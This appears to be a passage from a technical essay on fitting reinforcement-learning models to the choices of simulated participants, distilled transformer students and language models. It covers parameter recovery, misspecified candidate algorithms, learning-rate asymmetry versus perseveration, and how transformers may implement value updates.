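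| True reward weight | Average range of near-best weights | Lead needed to overcome the habit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | No lead is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 0.340 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.1, another arm would need a lead larger than the whole payoff scale to cause a switch. Repeating participants therefore never respond to rewards, and any weight below about 0.13 gives the same choices. Their learning rate cannot be recovered either, because it doesn't affect their choices. This matches Xie's data, where these participants stay on 92.5% of trials, exactly the rate the rule gives when the last arm always has the highest score. At 0.3, the required lead is 35 points, which is possible but unusual. From 0.5 upwards, ordinary differences between arms are enough to cause a switch, and the weights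 that fit nearly as well as the best one cover less than a tenth of the weight scale.

Model comparison did better in the small pilot mentioned earlier, which used the spatial task. BIC selected among habit alone, rewards alone and the mixture. It selected the correct model for all ten participants at weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, but made errors at 0.1 and 0.9. The mixture has three more parameters than habit alone and two more than rewards alone. With 120 choices in each fit, BIC selects the mixture only if it improves the fit by about 0.06 nats per choice over habit alone and 0.04 over rewards alone. A component with a weight of 0.1 often contributes less than that. Comparing the models' predictions on two further grids did not always identify the true model either. In every error, the selected model was a simplified version of the true one, so the pilot does not test whether model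 comparison confuses unrelated algorithms.

### Does good prediction show that the right dependence was found?

Researchers also use flexible networks to model choices, and may conclude that people rely little on rewards if a network predicts their choices almost as well without the rewards. Xie tested this reasoning on the simulated participants, whose true reliance on rewards is known from the equation. The predictors were recurrent networks and transformers trained from scratch, a fine-tuned LLaMA language model with 70 billion parameters, and a delta rule with softmax fitted to all training participants together.

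The main test keeps a participant's past choices but replaces the rewards with those another participant received on the same trials. Xie then measured how much worse each predictor and the true policy became at predicting the participant's actual choices. In the restless task at full reward weight, the swap worsened the true policy's predictions by 2.067 nats per choice, compared with 0.458 for the recurrent network, 0.194 for LLaMA and 0.084 for the transformer. Rewards alone guided the participants at this weight, so the results for LLaMA and the transformer badly understate how much the participants relied on them.

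The figure of 2.067 partly reflects how strongly the true policy concentrates its probability on one arm. That arm gets a probability of 0.925, so when the wrong rewards put a different arm on top, the arm actually chosen gets only 0.025. Xie's second measure is less sensitive to this. For each arm, it takes the difference between the change in probability that the swap causes in the predictor and the change it causes in the true policy. It then sums the absolute differences across arms and halves the total.

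| Predictor | Loss on the real histories (nats per choice) | Response error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.356 | 0 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Delta rule with softmax | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The true policy's losses before and after the swap imply that its favourite arm changed on about 64% of trials, so a predictor that ignored the swap would have a response error of about 0.57. The transformer does no better than that, and LLaMA does only slightly better, although LLaMA's predictions on the real histories are within 0.04 nats of the true policy's.

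The delta rule scores poorly in the first column because of the mismatch described above. At full weight its learning equation is exactly right, but it has the wrong choice rule and a single learning rate for everyone, which together worsen its score by 0.2 nats per choice. It responds more faithfully to the swap, probably also because its learning equation is right.

The networks can predict well with little help from rewards because past choices contain much of the same information. Someone who has chosen arm C for the last ten trials probably values it highly. A version of LLaMA that Xie trained without rewards still reached 0.475 nats, compared with 1.386 for guessing. In the real histories, choices and rewards agree, so a network can rely on either. After the swap they conflict, and participants seem to pass over their best arm on about 65% of trials instead of 7.5%. The networks had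 seen almost nothing like this in training, so the training loss did little to determine how they would respond.

The ranking reversed in the spatial task. At full weight, LLaMA predicted better than the delta rule (1.946 nats against 2.182) and also responded more faithfully to the swap (an error of 0.368 against 0.487). The delta rule cannot generalize between neighbouring squares, so its learning equation is wrong as well. Better prediction therefore doesn't generally come with a less faithful response, and each has to be measured. The LLaMA results come from a single training run per condition.

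The measured effect of removing rewards also depends on how they are removed. Deleting them from the transformer's input worsened its predictions by 0.257 nats at a weight of 0, where rewards have no influence on the true choices. Even for the true policy at full weight, replacing every reward with 50 worsened predictions about half as much as substituting another participant's rewards.

The correct equation, fitted to each participant, came much closer to the true policy than any network did. In the spatial task it lost 1.444 nats from the swap, compared with 1.504 for the true policy. In a separate set of participants on the restless task, it lost 1.873, compared with 2.060. So a fitted equation of the right form can respond to rewards in nearly the right way even when the fit leaves its parameters ambiguous.

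### What a trained student would add

Xie trained the transformers much as in algorithm distillation, but used them to model choices, which were generated by formulas in the main experiments. In a test of cognitive-model fitting on a student network, the network makes the choices and the cognitive models are fitted to them.

In control experiments that partly tested recovery, Xie gave trained networks new random output layers, let them play the restless task and fitted their choices. The delta rule reached losses of 1.385 and 1.386 nats, about the same as guessing, while newly trained recurrent networks reached 1.312 and 1.305. The networks with random output layers were not carrying out any named algorithm, so they had no true learning rate to recover. A full test needs a network that has one, such as a student distilled from a delta-rule teacher.

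The swap would be a useful test of such a student before fitting any models. The researcher would exchange the payoffs in the student's context and compare the resulting change in its choice probabilities with the change in the teacher's. A student that uses its own past choices as a stand-in for payoffs could fail this test even if it closely matches the teacher in ordinary play.

Fitting a student would also show how much small copying errors matter when two parameters trade off. Suppose the teacher has $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4$. For an exact copy, the log-odds of choosing A are $\alpha\beta$ after one win on A and $\alpha\beta(2-\alpha)$ after two, so their ratio gives the learning rate. Now suppose the student's probability of choosing A is exact after one win but too low by 0.005 after two, an error smaller than the average for Wu and colleagues' best student. The same calculation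 gives a learning rate of 0.15 and an inverse temperature of 1.3. Both are off by a factor of three, although the student's choices are almost indistinguishable from the teacher's.

Longer histories reduce the problem. If the student made an equally large error after 20 wins in a row, comparing that history with the same single win would give an estimated learning rate of 0.054. But long winning runs are rare unless an arm nearly always wins, and a student is probably least accurate on histories it seldom saw in training.

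## What does a fit report when the true algorithm is not among the candidates?

Fitting always selects a best candidate and parameter values for it, even when every candidate is wrong. Suppose a researcher fits only the delta rule with softmax to students that have perfectly learned a different algorithm. The next three results, for Bayesian averaging, Thompson sampling and UCB, are derivations for such students, not experimental findings.

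### Bayesian averaging: a learning rate that depends on session length

A Bayesian learner that starts by treating all win probabilities as equally likely matches a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Fitting a delta rule with a fixed learning rate summarizes all these rates with one number.

We can calculate roughly what that number would be. Let both estimates start at 0.5, let the arms' win probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and choose the learning rate that minimizes the average squared gap between the two estimates over an arm's first $N$ tries:

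| Tries per arm | Best fixed learning rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.095 |
| 200 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 |

The delta rule lags behind the Bayesian estimate early on, when that estimate moves quickly, if its learning rate $\alpha$ is low, and jumps around later, when the estimate has almost stopped moving, if $\alpha$ is high. Over a session of length $N$, the early lag adds up to about $1/(2\alpha)$ and the later jumps to about $N\alpha$ in the same units. The best compromise is therefore close to $1/\sqrt{2N}$, so the fitted rate halves when the session is four times as long.

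A likelihood fit would give somewhat different numbers, because the inverse temperature can compensate for part of the mismatch, but the rate should still fall with session length. If one laboratory gave a student 10 tries per arm and another gave the same student 200, they might therefore report learning rates of 0.19 and 0.05 and disagree about how fast it learns. Wang and colleagues reported learning rates of 0.09 to 0.33 for language models, and this calculation gives the same range for a Bayesian averager with between 1 and about 55 tries per arm. A low fitted rate is therefore weak evidence of slow learning, though the match doesn't show that the language models are Bayesian. Fitting early and late tries separately would help distinguish the two algorithms, since a true delta rule should have the same rate in both.

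### Thompson sampling: falling randomness or slow learning

Suppose a Thompson sampler has seen 3 wins and 1 loss on arm A, and 1 win and 1 loss on arm B. Its average estimates are 2/3 and 1/2, and it chooses A with probability 5/7. If a softmax used the same two estimates, it would need an inverse temperature of

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(5/2)}{2/3 - 1/2} \approx 5.5$$

With ten times as many wins and losses on each arm, the sampler chooses A with probability 0.972. The estimates are now 0.738 and 0.5, so the softmax needs $\beta \approx 15$ to match that probability. For small differences between the arms, the required $\beta$ is roughly $1.6/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the sampler's two draws. A researcher who let $\beta$ vary over the session would report that the student's choices were becoming less random. But the sampler still draws one value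 per arm and takes the higher, and only its beliefs have become more precise.

This is what happens if the fitted values equal the sampler's own estimates. A real fit also adjusts the learning rate, which can hide the change. Take a delta rule that starts at 0, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10.1$. Its values are still small after a few tries, so its choices are fairly random at first and become sharper as the values grow:

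| History | Thompson sampling chooses A | Delta rule chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3 wins, 1 loss; B: 1 win, 1 loss | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Ten times as many of each | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| The same, with A's losses all at the end | 0.972 | 0.82 |
| The same, with A's losses all at the start | 0.972 | 0.991 |

In the first two rows, and for arm B throughout, the delta rule's values are averaged over every possible order of wins and losses. With a constant inverse temperature, the delta rule fits the histories in those two rows almost perfectly, and the fitted parameters would describe a slow learner with stable randomness. Only the order of A's payoffs reveals the mistake. The same applies to an ideal decision-pretrained transformer, although trained ones only approximate posterior sampling.

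### UCB: exploration that looks like noise or a habit of switching

Wu and colleagues write the UCB score of an arm as its average payoff plus a bonus,

$$\hat\mu_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where $t$ is the number of the coming trial, $N_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $c = 1.5$, arm A has averaged 0.7 over 10 tries and arm B 0.5 over 4. On trial 15, A scores 1.48 and B scores 1.73, so UCB takes B, the arm that looks worse. It would do so for any $c$ above about 0.66. A softmax with a positive $\beta$ always favors the higher value, so it can only count this choice as noise.

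The amount of noise would also seem to change over time. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.7 and B always gives 0.5, and the fitted values have settled at those rewards. UCB chooses B on about 30 of the first 100 trials and about 109 of the next 900. The best-fitting $\beta$ is 4.2 for the first period and about 10 for the second, although UCB makes no random choices in either.

If the candidate also has a term for repeating the last choice, the fit would wrongly report a strong habit of switching. In this example UCB never takes B twice in a row, because each try of B reduces its bonus enough that A scores higher again. With other terms in the model, the error can go the opposite way, as in Zhang and colleagues' fit, which incorrectly showed a habit of repeating in UCB's choices.

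### Unequal learning rates in a language model

The same problem affects one of the best-known results from fitting delta rules to language models. Schubert and colleagues had Claude v1.3 visit four imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines that paid 0.5 dollars or nothing. The machines' win probabilities were 0.25 and 0.25 in one casino, 0.75 and 0.75 in another, and 0.25 and 0.75 in the other two. They made 50 runs, each with 24 visits per casino.

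They fitted an ordinary delta rule and a version with separate learning rates for payoffs that were better and worse than expected. The comparison clearly favored the version with two rates, which had an average posterior probability of 0.93 against the ordinary rule. Its learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected payoffs and 0.10 for worse ones. People show the same pattern in a matching experiment, but less strongly.

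With these numbers, the fitted model is a very persistent player. A machine's value starts at 0.25 dollars and rises to 0.47 after one win. It then takes six losses in a row to bring the value below that of a machine the player has never tried.

In other versions of the task, the prompt also gave the payoff of the machine that Claude had not chosen. The pattern reversed for those payoffs, with the fitted model learning more from them when they were worse than expected. When the prompt said that someone else had played, a single learning rate was enough for that person's payoffs, while the rates for Claude's own choices were 0.35 and 0.08. Schubert and colleagues found the same three patterns in the transformers they had trained with reward, and concluded that updating beliefs unequally is rational here.

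But Schubert and colleagues drew the training bandits' win probabilities from a uniform distribution. With that prior, the Bayesian estimate moves by the same fraction of the prediction error after a win as after a loss. So if the transformers came close to Bayes-optimal play, as they expected, the unequal learning rates probably describe something other than unequal belief updating.

The shrinking steps described above might explain the pattern. After 8 wins in 10 tries, a Bayesian learner's estimate is 0.75, and six straight losses lower it to 0.5. A delta rule with a rate of 0.19 falls from 0.75 to below 0.5 after two losses. A rate below 0.08 would keep the estimate above 0.5 through five losses, but the first win would raise it from 0.5 to only 0.54, compared with 0.67 for the Bayesian learner. A delta rule with a large rate for wins and a small one for losses can learn quickly at first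 and still keep preferring a good arm later. This explanation is untested, and the candidates that Schubert and colleagues describe include neither a shrinking learning rate nor a tendency to repeat choices, though they acknowledge that some other process could be producing the pattern.

### When repetition passes for unequal learning

Psychologists have argued for years about repetition as an explanation of the same pattern in people. The usual model of it is a choice kernel like the one in Wilson and Collins's comparison. It gives each arm a choice trace $C$, which rises when the agent chooses the arm and decays when it does not:

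$$C_{t+1}(k) = C_t(k) + \tau\,[\mathbf{1}(k \text{ chosen}) - C_t(k)], \qquad P_t(k) \propto e^{\beta Q_t(k) + \varphi C_t(k)}$$

$\tau$ sets how fast the trace changes, and $\varphi$ sets how strongly it affects choice. A positive $\varphi$ means the agent tends to repeat its choices.

An example shows how this can produce a false asymmetry. Suppose an agent learns equally from wins and losses, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 3$, $\varphi = 1.5$, $\tau = 0.5$, traces that start at 0 and values that start at 0.5. After a win on arm A, its log-odds of choosing A again are 1.5, half from the value and half from the trace. If it then chooses A again and loses, they fall to 0.75. A model with the same $\beta$ and no trace can match both figures exactly, but only with a learning rate of 1 for wins and 0.25 for losses.

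Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this with simulated learners, repeating an earlier result of Katahira's. They also found the reverse error. When the simulated learners had unequal learning rates and no tendency to repeat choices, fitting a model with a choice trace and equal rates falsely showed a tendency to repeat. A hybrid model that allowed both unequal rates and a choice trace recovered the truth in each case.

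They then fitted the models to 143 people for each version of a two-armed task. Without a choice trace, the fits showed the familiar asymmetry. It remained when the trace covered only the latest choice but disappeared when the trace reached further back. They also reanalyzed two older data sets. The evidence for asymmetry also mostly disappeared in one, but it remained in the other, where people learned more from losses.

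*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reanalyzed more data, from nine experiments with 363 participants, and came to a different conclusion. Adding a gradual choice trace significantly reduced the asymmetry, but it remained across the experiments as a whole and in most of them individually.

Both sides relied on the hybrid model to separate the two explanations. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) tested whether it can. They fitted a model with a choice trace and equal learning rates to each participant's data from ten published experiments. They then used the fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 new data sets per participant and fitted the hybrid model to these. Although the simulated learners had equal learning rates, the hybrid fits showed a significant asymmetry in nearly every experiment.

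Part of the cause was the fitting procedure, which assumed in advance that $\varphi$ was probably close to 0. The fit therefore underestimated repetition, and the learning rates shifted to compensate. Dropping the assumption made the false asymmetry much smaller but did not remove it. In simulations of one common design, the asymmetry remained significant until there were about 7,000 trials without the assumption, or around 100,000 with it. The actual experiments had 200 to 400. Averaging over participants doesn't remove the asymmetry either. In a simulated group that tended on average to switch, the strong repeaters still produced a positive average asymmetry of 0.04.

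Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared each experiment's asymmetry with the amount that repetition alone would produce in their simulations. It was significantly larger in five of the ten experiments, or four when they divided the difference between the learning rates by their sum. Across all ten, it was significant on both measures. So unequal learning in people is probably real, but smaller and less consistent than the original fits suggested.

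The gap between Claude's two learning rates, 0.77, is far above the human average of about 0.1 that Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimate, so the small-sample error of a hybrid model is unlikely to explain it. But Schubert and colleagues did not fit a hybrid model, and leaving out repetition can create a large gap, as the example with rates of 1 and 0.25 shows. Repetition could also account for the other two patterns. Learning less from payoffs that count against a choice has the same effect as a tendency to repeat that choice, and a trace of Claude's own choices would not build up while someone else was playing.

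### A test that repetition cannot affect

With a student whose exact choice probabilities are available, a researcher can avoid the problem. Let the student choose arm A twice, and compare four histories in which the payoffs are win–win, win–loss, loss–win and loss–loss. If $L$ is the log-odds of choosing A next, calculate

$$S = L_{WW} - L_{WL} - L_{LW} + L_{LL}$$

All four histories contain the same choices, so any choice trace is the same in each and cancels out. For a delta rule with separate rates $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$, and a value of $q$ for arm A before the two choices,

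$$S = -\beta\,(\alpha_+ - \alpha_-)\,[\alpha_+(1-q) + \alpha_- q]$$

With equal learning rates $S$ is exactly 0, and with a larger rate for wins it is negative. Katahira's method for human data uses the same interaction between the last two payoffs, but has to estimate it from sampled choices. If the interaction is measured in probabilities, a habit of repeating choices can distort it. Suppose the habit gives log-odds of 2 and each win adds 1. The probability of repeating is then 0.88 after no wins, 0.95 after one and 0.98 after two. The second win adds less only because the probability is already near 1, but this looks like the effect of unequal learning rates.

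The test still depends on the assumption that the student follows some delta rule. For a Thompson sampler that has never tried arm B and had one win on A before the two choices, $S$ is 0.17, and a reader would conclude that it learns more from losses. If the earlier payoff was a loss, $S$ is −0.17, and the reader would conclude that it learns more from wins. Repeating the test after different histories would expose the error, because in a delta rule the sign of $S$ cannot change with the starting value.

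### Working memory and habit in place of learned values

The delta rule itself may be the wrong part of the model. Anne Collins argued in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) that people can learn from rewards without computing values the way reinforcement-learning models assume. In Collins's account, a fast working memory with limited capacity uses the feedback, a slower process forms habits without using it, and together they produce behavior that resembles reinforcement learning.

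The evidence comes from tasks in which people learn the correct response to each of several pictures. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* describes a typical version with two to five pictures per block, three possible responses and ten presentations of each picture. More pictures or longer gaps between presentations of the same picture increase the load on working memory but should not affect a delta rule.

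*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* reports that people were good at avoiding their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures but not when there were many. Models that combined working memory with a slower process of ordinary reinforcement learning did not reproduce this, even when the slow process learned nothing from errors. Across six data sets, the best model had a slow process that treated "incorrect" exactly like "correct". It strengthened whatever response the person had just made, so it tracked how often they had made each response rather than how well each had been rewarded.

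A fit could miss this because few choices may distinguish the delta rule from the habit process. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, starting values are 0, and a person has given the correct response to a picture six times and one particular wrong response three times. The correct response has a value of 0.47 under the delta rule and the same strength under the habit process, because every correct response also earned a reward. Only the wrong response differs, with a value of 0 under the delta rule and a strength of 0.27 under the habit process. If working memory keeps mistakes rare, very few choices depend on this difference.

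A transformer has its whole context available, so adding pictures may not strain its memory as it does a person's. A more direct test would compare the probability of a wrong response the student has already made several times with that of a wrong response it has never made. A delta rule starting at 0 makes the two equally likely, whereas a habit makes the repeated mistake more likely and a memory of the feedback makes the untried response more likely. These two effects could cancel out, so the comparison should cover histories with different numbers of mistakes.

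### Does a longer list of candidates help?

Each of these errors would shrink if the missing process were among the candidates. But the hybrid model shows that adding the right term is not always enough, because separating two terms that explain the same choices takes far more data. A student can produce the 7,000 or 100,000 trials required. Because its weights never change, a researcher can also pool separate runs, provided its in-context algorithm doesn't settle into a different teacher's behavior on each run.

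A longer list of candidates can still leave out something important. Eckstein and colleagues tried many variants of the delta rule on their human data, including forgetting and repetition, and settled on a model with six free parameters. The recurrent network described earlier still predicted people's choices much better. Such a flexible network can show that a whole family of candidates is inadequate, which comparing models within the family cannot do, but it doesn't show what is missing. With a student, the exact choice probabilities are enough to reveal that the candidates are inadequate.

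### Separating UCB from Thompson sampling by regression

Another option is to measure how uncertainty affects choice without committing to one algorithm. Samuel Gershman proposed a regression for this purpose in work on human exploration. For two arms, it predicts the probability of choosing A as

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\,\mathrm{RU} + w_3\,\frac{V}{\mathrm{TU}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $V$ is the difference between the arms' estimated values. RU, the relative uncertainty, is the standard deviation of the belief about A minus that of the belief about B. TU, the total uncertainty, is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations.

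UCB adds a bonus to the more uncertain arm, so it should give a positive $w_2$. Thompson sampling becomes more random when the agent is uncertain about both arms, so it should give a positive $w_3$. With normally distributed beliefs, a Thompson sampler chooses A with probability exactly $\Phi(V/\mathrm{TU})$, which means $w_3 = 1$ and the other weights are 0. This formula is also a good approximation for wins and losses. On the two histories that needed inverse temperatures of 5.5 and 15, which looked like a fall in randomness, the formula gives 0.720 and 0.973 with the same weights, compared with true probabilities of 0.714 and 0.972.

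The regression matches UCB less closely. In the example where UCB chose the worse-looking arm, $V$ is 0.167 and RU is −0.058 if beliefs start uniform, so the regression predicts that choice only if $w_2$ is more than 2.9 times $w_1$ (taking $w_3$ as 0). UCB's bonus also keeps growing with the logarithm of the trial number, while a standard deviation does not. Because standard UCB never chooses randomly, the fitted weights can grow without limit, so the researcher would again need the softmax version.

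The regression will produce weights for any agent, so it does not solve the problem of algorithms outside the list. The slow delta rule from the table above has no representation of uncertainty, yet on the first two histories its choices fit the regression with $w_3 \approx 0.97$ and 0.96, and $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. A researcher would conclude from these histories that it was a Thompson sampler. The last two rows would show the mistake. They have the same $V$, RU and TU as the second row, so the regression has to predict the same probability for all three, but the delta rule's probabilities are 0.967, 0.82 and 0.991.

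A habit of switching can similarly look like UCB. An agent that avoids its recent choices tends to pick the arm it has tried less, which is usually the more uncertain one, so $w_2$ is positive. Adding a choice trace to the regression should help, but the trace and the uncertainty are correlated in ordinary play. With a student, the researcher can vary them separately by giving it histories that have the same number of tries and the same payoffs on each arm but end in different choices.

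### Running the fitted model

The remaining check is to run the fitted model by itself, as Wilson and Collins recommend, and look for behavior it fails to reproduce. In the UCB example, a softmax fitted to the first 100 trials chooses B 30% of the time, as UCB does. But it would choose B twice in a row about nine times in 100 trials, which UCB never does. Counting repeated choices would therefore reveal a mismatch that comparing average choices would miss.

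When the true algorithm is Bayesian averaging and the fitted model is a fixed-rate delta rule, the fitted model's estimates vary too much late in the session. After 200 tries of an arm that wins 70% of the time, the Bayesian estimate typically varies by about 0.03 from one run to another, while the estimate from the best fixed-rate delta rule for a session of that length varies by about 0.07. If the student's choices depend on small differences between arms, the fitted model will therefore switch too often late in the session, even if its overall rate of switching is right.

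These checks work only if the researcher looks at behavior on which the possible explanations differ. Vidal-Perez and colleagues examined three patterns that earlier work had proposed as signs of unequal learning rates. Two of them were a strong preference between two equally good arms and slow adjustment after the good and bad arms swap. Simulated learners with equal rates and a tendency to repeat their choices showed both. A model with unequal rates could therefore pass both checks when the student was only repeating its choices.

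The other pattern was a preference for a risky arm over a safe one with the same average payoff. Repetition produces the opposite preference, so this pattern does distinguish the explanations. But in the simulations it appeared only when the asymmetry was larger than people typically show, and a tendency to repeat could cancel it. For a student with rates as far apart as Claude's fitted 0.87 and 0.10, the preference might be large enough to see.

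## Can a fit match the choices and still name the wrong computation?

Suppose the delta rule is among the candidates, the fit recovers its parameters exactly, and the fitted model gives the student's choice probabilities after every possible history. Even this perfect match doesn't support the claim that the student keeps a value for each arm and, after each payoff, corrects it by a fraction of the prediction error (the gap between the payoff and the current value). Other calculations produce exactly the same values.

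### Three ways to compute one value

Take a single arm with a learning rate of 0.2, a starting value of 0.5 and payoffs of 1, 0, 1 and 1. The delta rule moves the value from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.48, 0.584 and finally 0.6672. Each step keeps 80% of the old value and adds 20% of the new payoff. Applying this step repeatedly gives the weighted sum of payoffs introduced earlier, plus a term for the starting value:

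$$Q_n = (1-\alpha)^n Q_0 + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{n-j}\, r_j$$

In this example, the payoffs' weights shrink by a fifth with each step into the past:

| | Start | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 | Payoff 3 | Payoff 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight | 0.4096 | 0.1024 | 0.128 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Product | 0.2048 | 0.1024 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.6672 |

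An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It gives every earlier position in the input a score, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula as the softmax choice rule. Its output is the average of the positions' contents under those weights. If the $j$-th payoff has a score of $-j\ln 0.8$ (about $0.223j$), and a marker at the start of the history holds the starting value and has a score of $-\ln 0.2$ (about 1.609), the weights are exactly those in the table. The same scores give the right weights after any number of payoffs. With several arms, the network needs one such calculation per arm, an earlier layer that numbers the arm's tries, and scores for the other arms' payoffs that are low enough to make their weights negligible.

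This network stores no value from one trial to the next and never subtracts a value from a payoff. It computes 0.584 when it chooses after the third payoff, but it doesn't use that number to compute 0.6672.

A third method merges the updates from neighboring payoffs. Each payoff $r$ turns a value $Q$ into $0.8Q + 0.2r$, so the first two payoffs together turn it into $0.64Q + 0.16$ and the last two into $0.64Q + 0.36$. Applying the first merged update and then the second gives $0.4096Q + 0.4624$, which is again 0.6672 when $Q$ is 0.5. Merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on takes seven rounds for 100 payoffs.

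Since the three methods agree on every history, they assign the same likelihood to any given data set. Neither more trials nor exact choice probabilities would distinguish them. *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* shows a similar equivalence between a softmax learning model and a logistic regression on past rewards and choices, and the regression needs no stored values.

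### What transformers can represent

Transformers can also carry out updates literally. Wu and colleagues prove this with a construction that gives each turn its own workspace in the input. Three attention heads at the workspace fetch the latest feedback, the latest action and the state from the previous turn's workspace. A small network at the same position then computes the new state. Each pass through this block fills in the next turn's state, starting with the first, so a history of 100 turns takes 100 passes, plus one more block to read out the choice. If the state is just a sum of separate contributions from each trial, like UCB's tries and payoff totals, three blocks are enough for any fixed maximum length.

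This need for depth can rule out some mechanisms. While a transformer processes its input, a result computed at one position can reach a later position only through a higher attention layer, so passing a value from each trial to the next takes at least one layer per trial. The students of Wu and colleagues had six layers, and their training histories ran to 16 steps, so they cannot have passed a state along one turn at a time over a full history. They could still have combined several updates in one layer. Similarly, a six-layer student of a delta rule that plays 200 trials can't be carrying a value from each trial to the next, however well the delta rule fits its choices. A model can avoid this limit by writing intermediate results into its own input. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which each written step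 carries out one update.

The best-known constructions concern temporal-difference (TD) learning, which extends the delta rule to sequences of states. It moves the value of a state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer with certain weights performs one TD update in each layer. They used linear attention, which leaves out the exponential step. The updates run through the layers rather than the trials. Each layer averages the corrections from all the experience in the context and applies them at once, and the process restarts from zero for each new query.

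With one arm, no future rewards and a step size of 0.2, each layer would move the estimate a fifth of the way towards the average payoff. For payoffs of 1, 0, 1 and 1, the average is 0.75, and the estimates after the three layers are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.366. The payoffs 1, 1, 1 and 0 give the same estimates, whereas the trial-by-trial delta rule ends at 0.6672 for the first order and 0.5952 for the second. This network therefore does not behave like psychology's delta rule, even though it computes prediction errors. The attention layer described above behaves exactly like the delta rule but computes no prediction errors. Saying that a transformer implements TD learning is therefore different from saying that it updates a value after each trial, although both descriptions use the same vocabulary.

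### What training produces

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might produce different ones. Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested this by training a three-layer linear transformer to estimate state values on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, with every weight free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched their construction, up to scale. The transformer did not learn TD when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same description of the states. The researchers also constructed weights for three other learning algorithms but left open whether training would produce those weights.

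The mathematical results on training are weaker. For a single layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that weights of a certain form keep that form during training, but did not prove that training produces it. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in transformers that reuse one layer and have many weights fixed at zero, the TD weights achieve the lowest possible loss as the number of layers grows without limit. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends this to softmax attention when the context also grows without limit. Other weights might achieve the same loss with a different calculation, so neither result shows which calculation a trained network performs.

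*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that training converges if it starts close enough to the right weights and the training tasks are varied enough. The transformer receives the current value parameters in its input and is trained to output the teacher's updated parameters, rather than the teacher's actions. A value is stored and updated because the program around the network passes it back in each time. Algorithm distillation trains only on actions, so it doesn't guarantee this.

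Some networks trained on prediction and tracking tasks do not use step-by-step updating. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers to predict symbols from a source that switches among three hidden states. An ideal predictor updates its beliefs about the hidden state after every symbol. The trained attention layer instead took a weighted sum over the earlier symbols, with weights that shrank exponentially with distance. For one source, the weights should in theory be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, the same decay as in a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.45.

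The rest of the network then transformed this sum into something close to the ideal beliefs, and the geometry of the final activity closely matched theirs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a linear formula can read such beliefs from a transformer's activity. But a network with a single attention layer can't pass an updated belief from symbol to symbol, so finding the beliefs inside it can't show that it updates them recursively.

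Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found the merging method in language models trained to report the order of a set of objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. Some models combined neighboring rearrangements, then combined the results. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then merged rearrangements to get the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking in either group. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Several students of one delta-rule teacher might likewise make the same choices by different methods, so a researcher would have to check the mechanism in each student.

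### The teacher's state inside the student

Wu and colleagues looked for the teachers' states in their distilled students, whose choice probabilities were very close to the teachers'. They froze each student and fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts the teacher's state from the student's internal activity. UCB's state is the number of tries and the total payoff for each of four arms, and Q-learning's is a table of 15 values. They then applied the teacher's update rule to the decoded state and compared the result with the state decoded one step later.

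| Average error | UCB: state | UCB: update | Q-learning: state | Q-learning: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Untrained network | 1.000 | 0.308 | 0.895 | 0.216 |
| Student, feedback shuffled | 0.741 | 0.697 | 1.062 | 0.986 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the quantity being decoded, so always guessing the average would give a state error of about 1. Shuffling the feedback between histories removed most of the accuracy. The UCB error rose less because the number of tries can still be read from the choices. Another control permuted the target states, so that each pattern of activity was paired with the wrong state. This gave a state error of 0.994 for UCB and 1.005 for Q-learning, which is evidence that the probe was not so flexible that it could fit anything.

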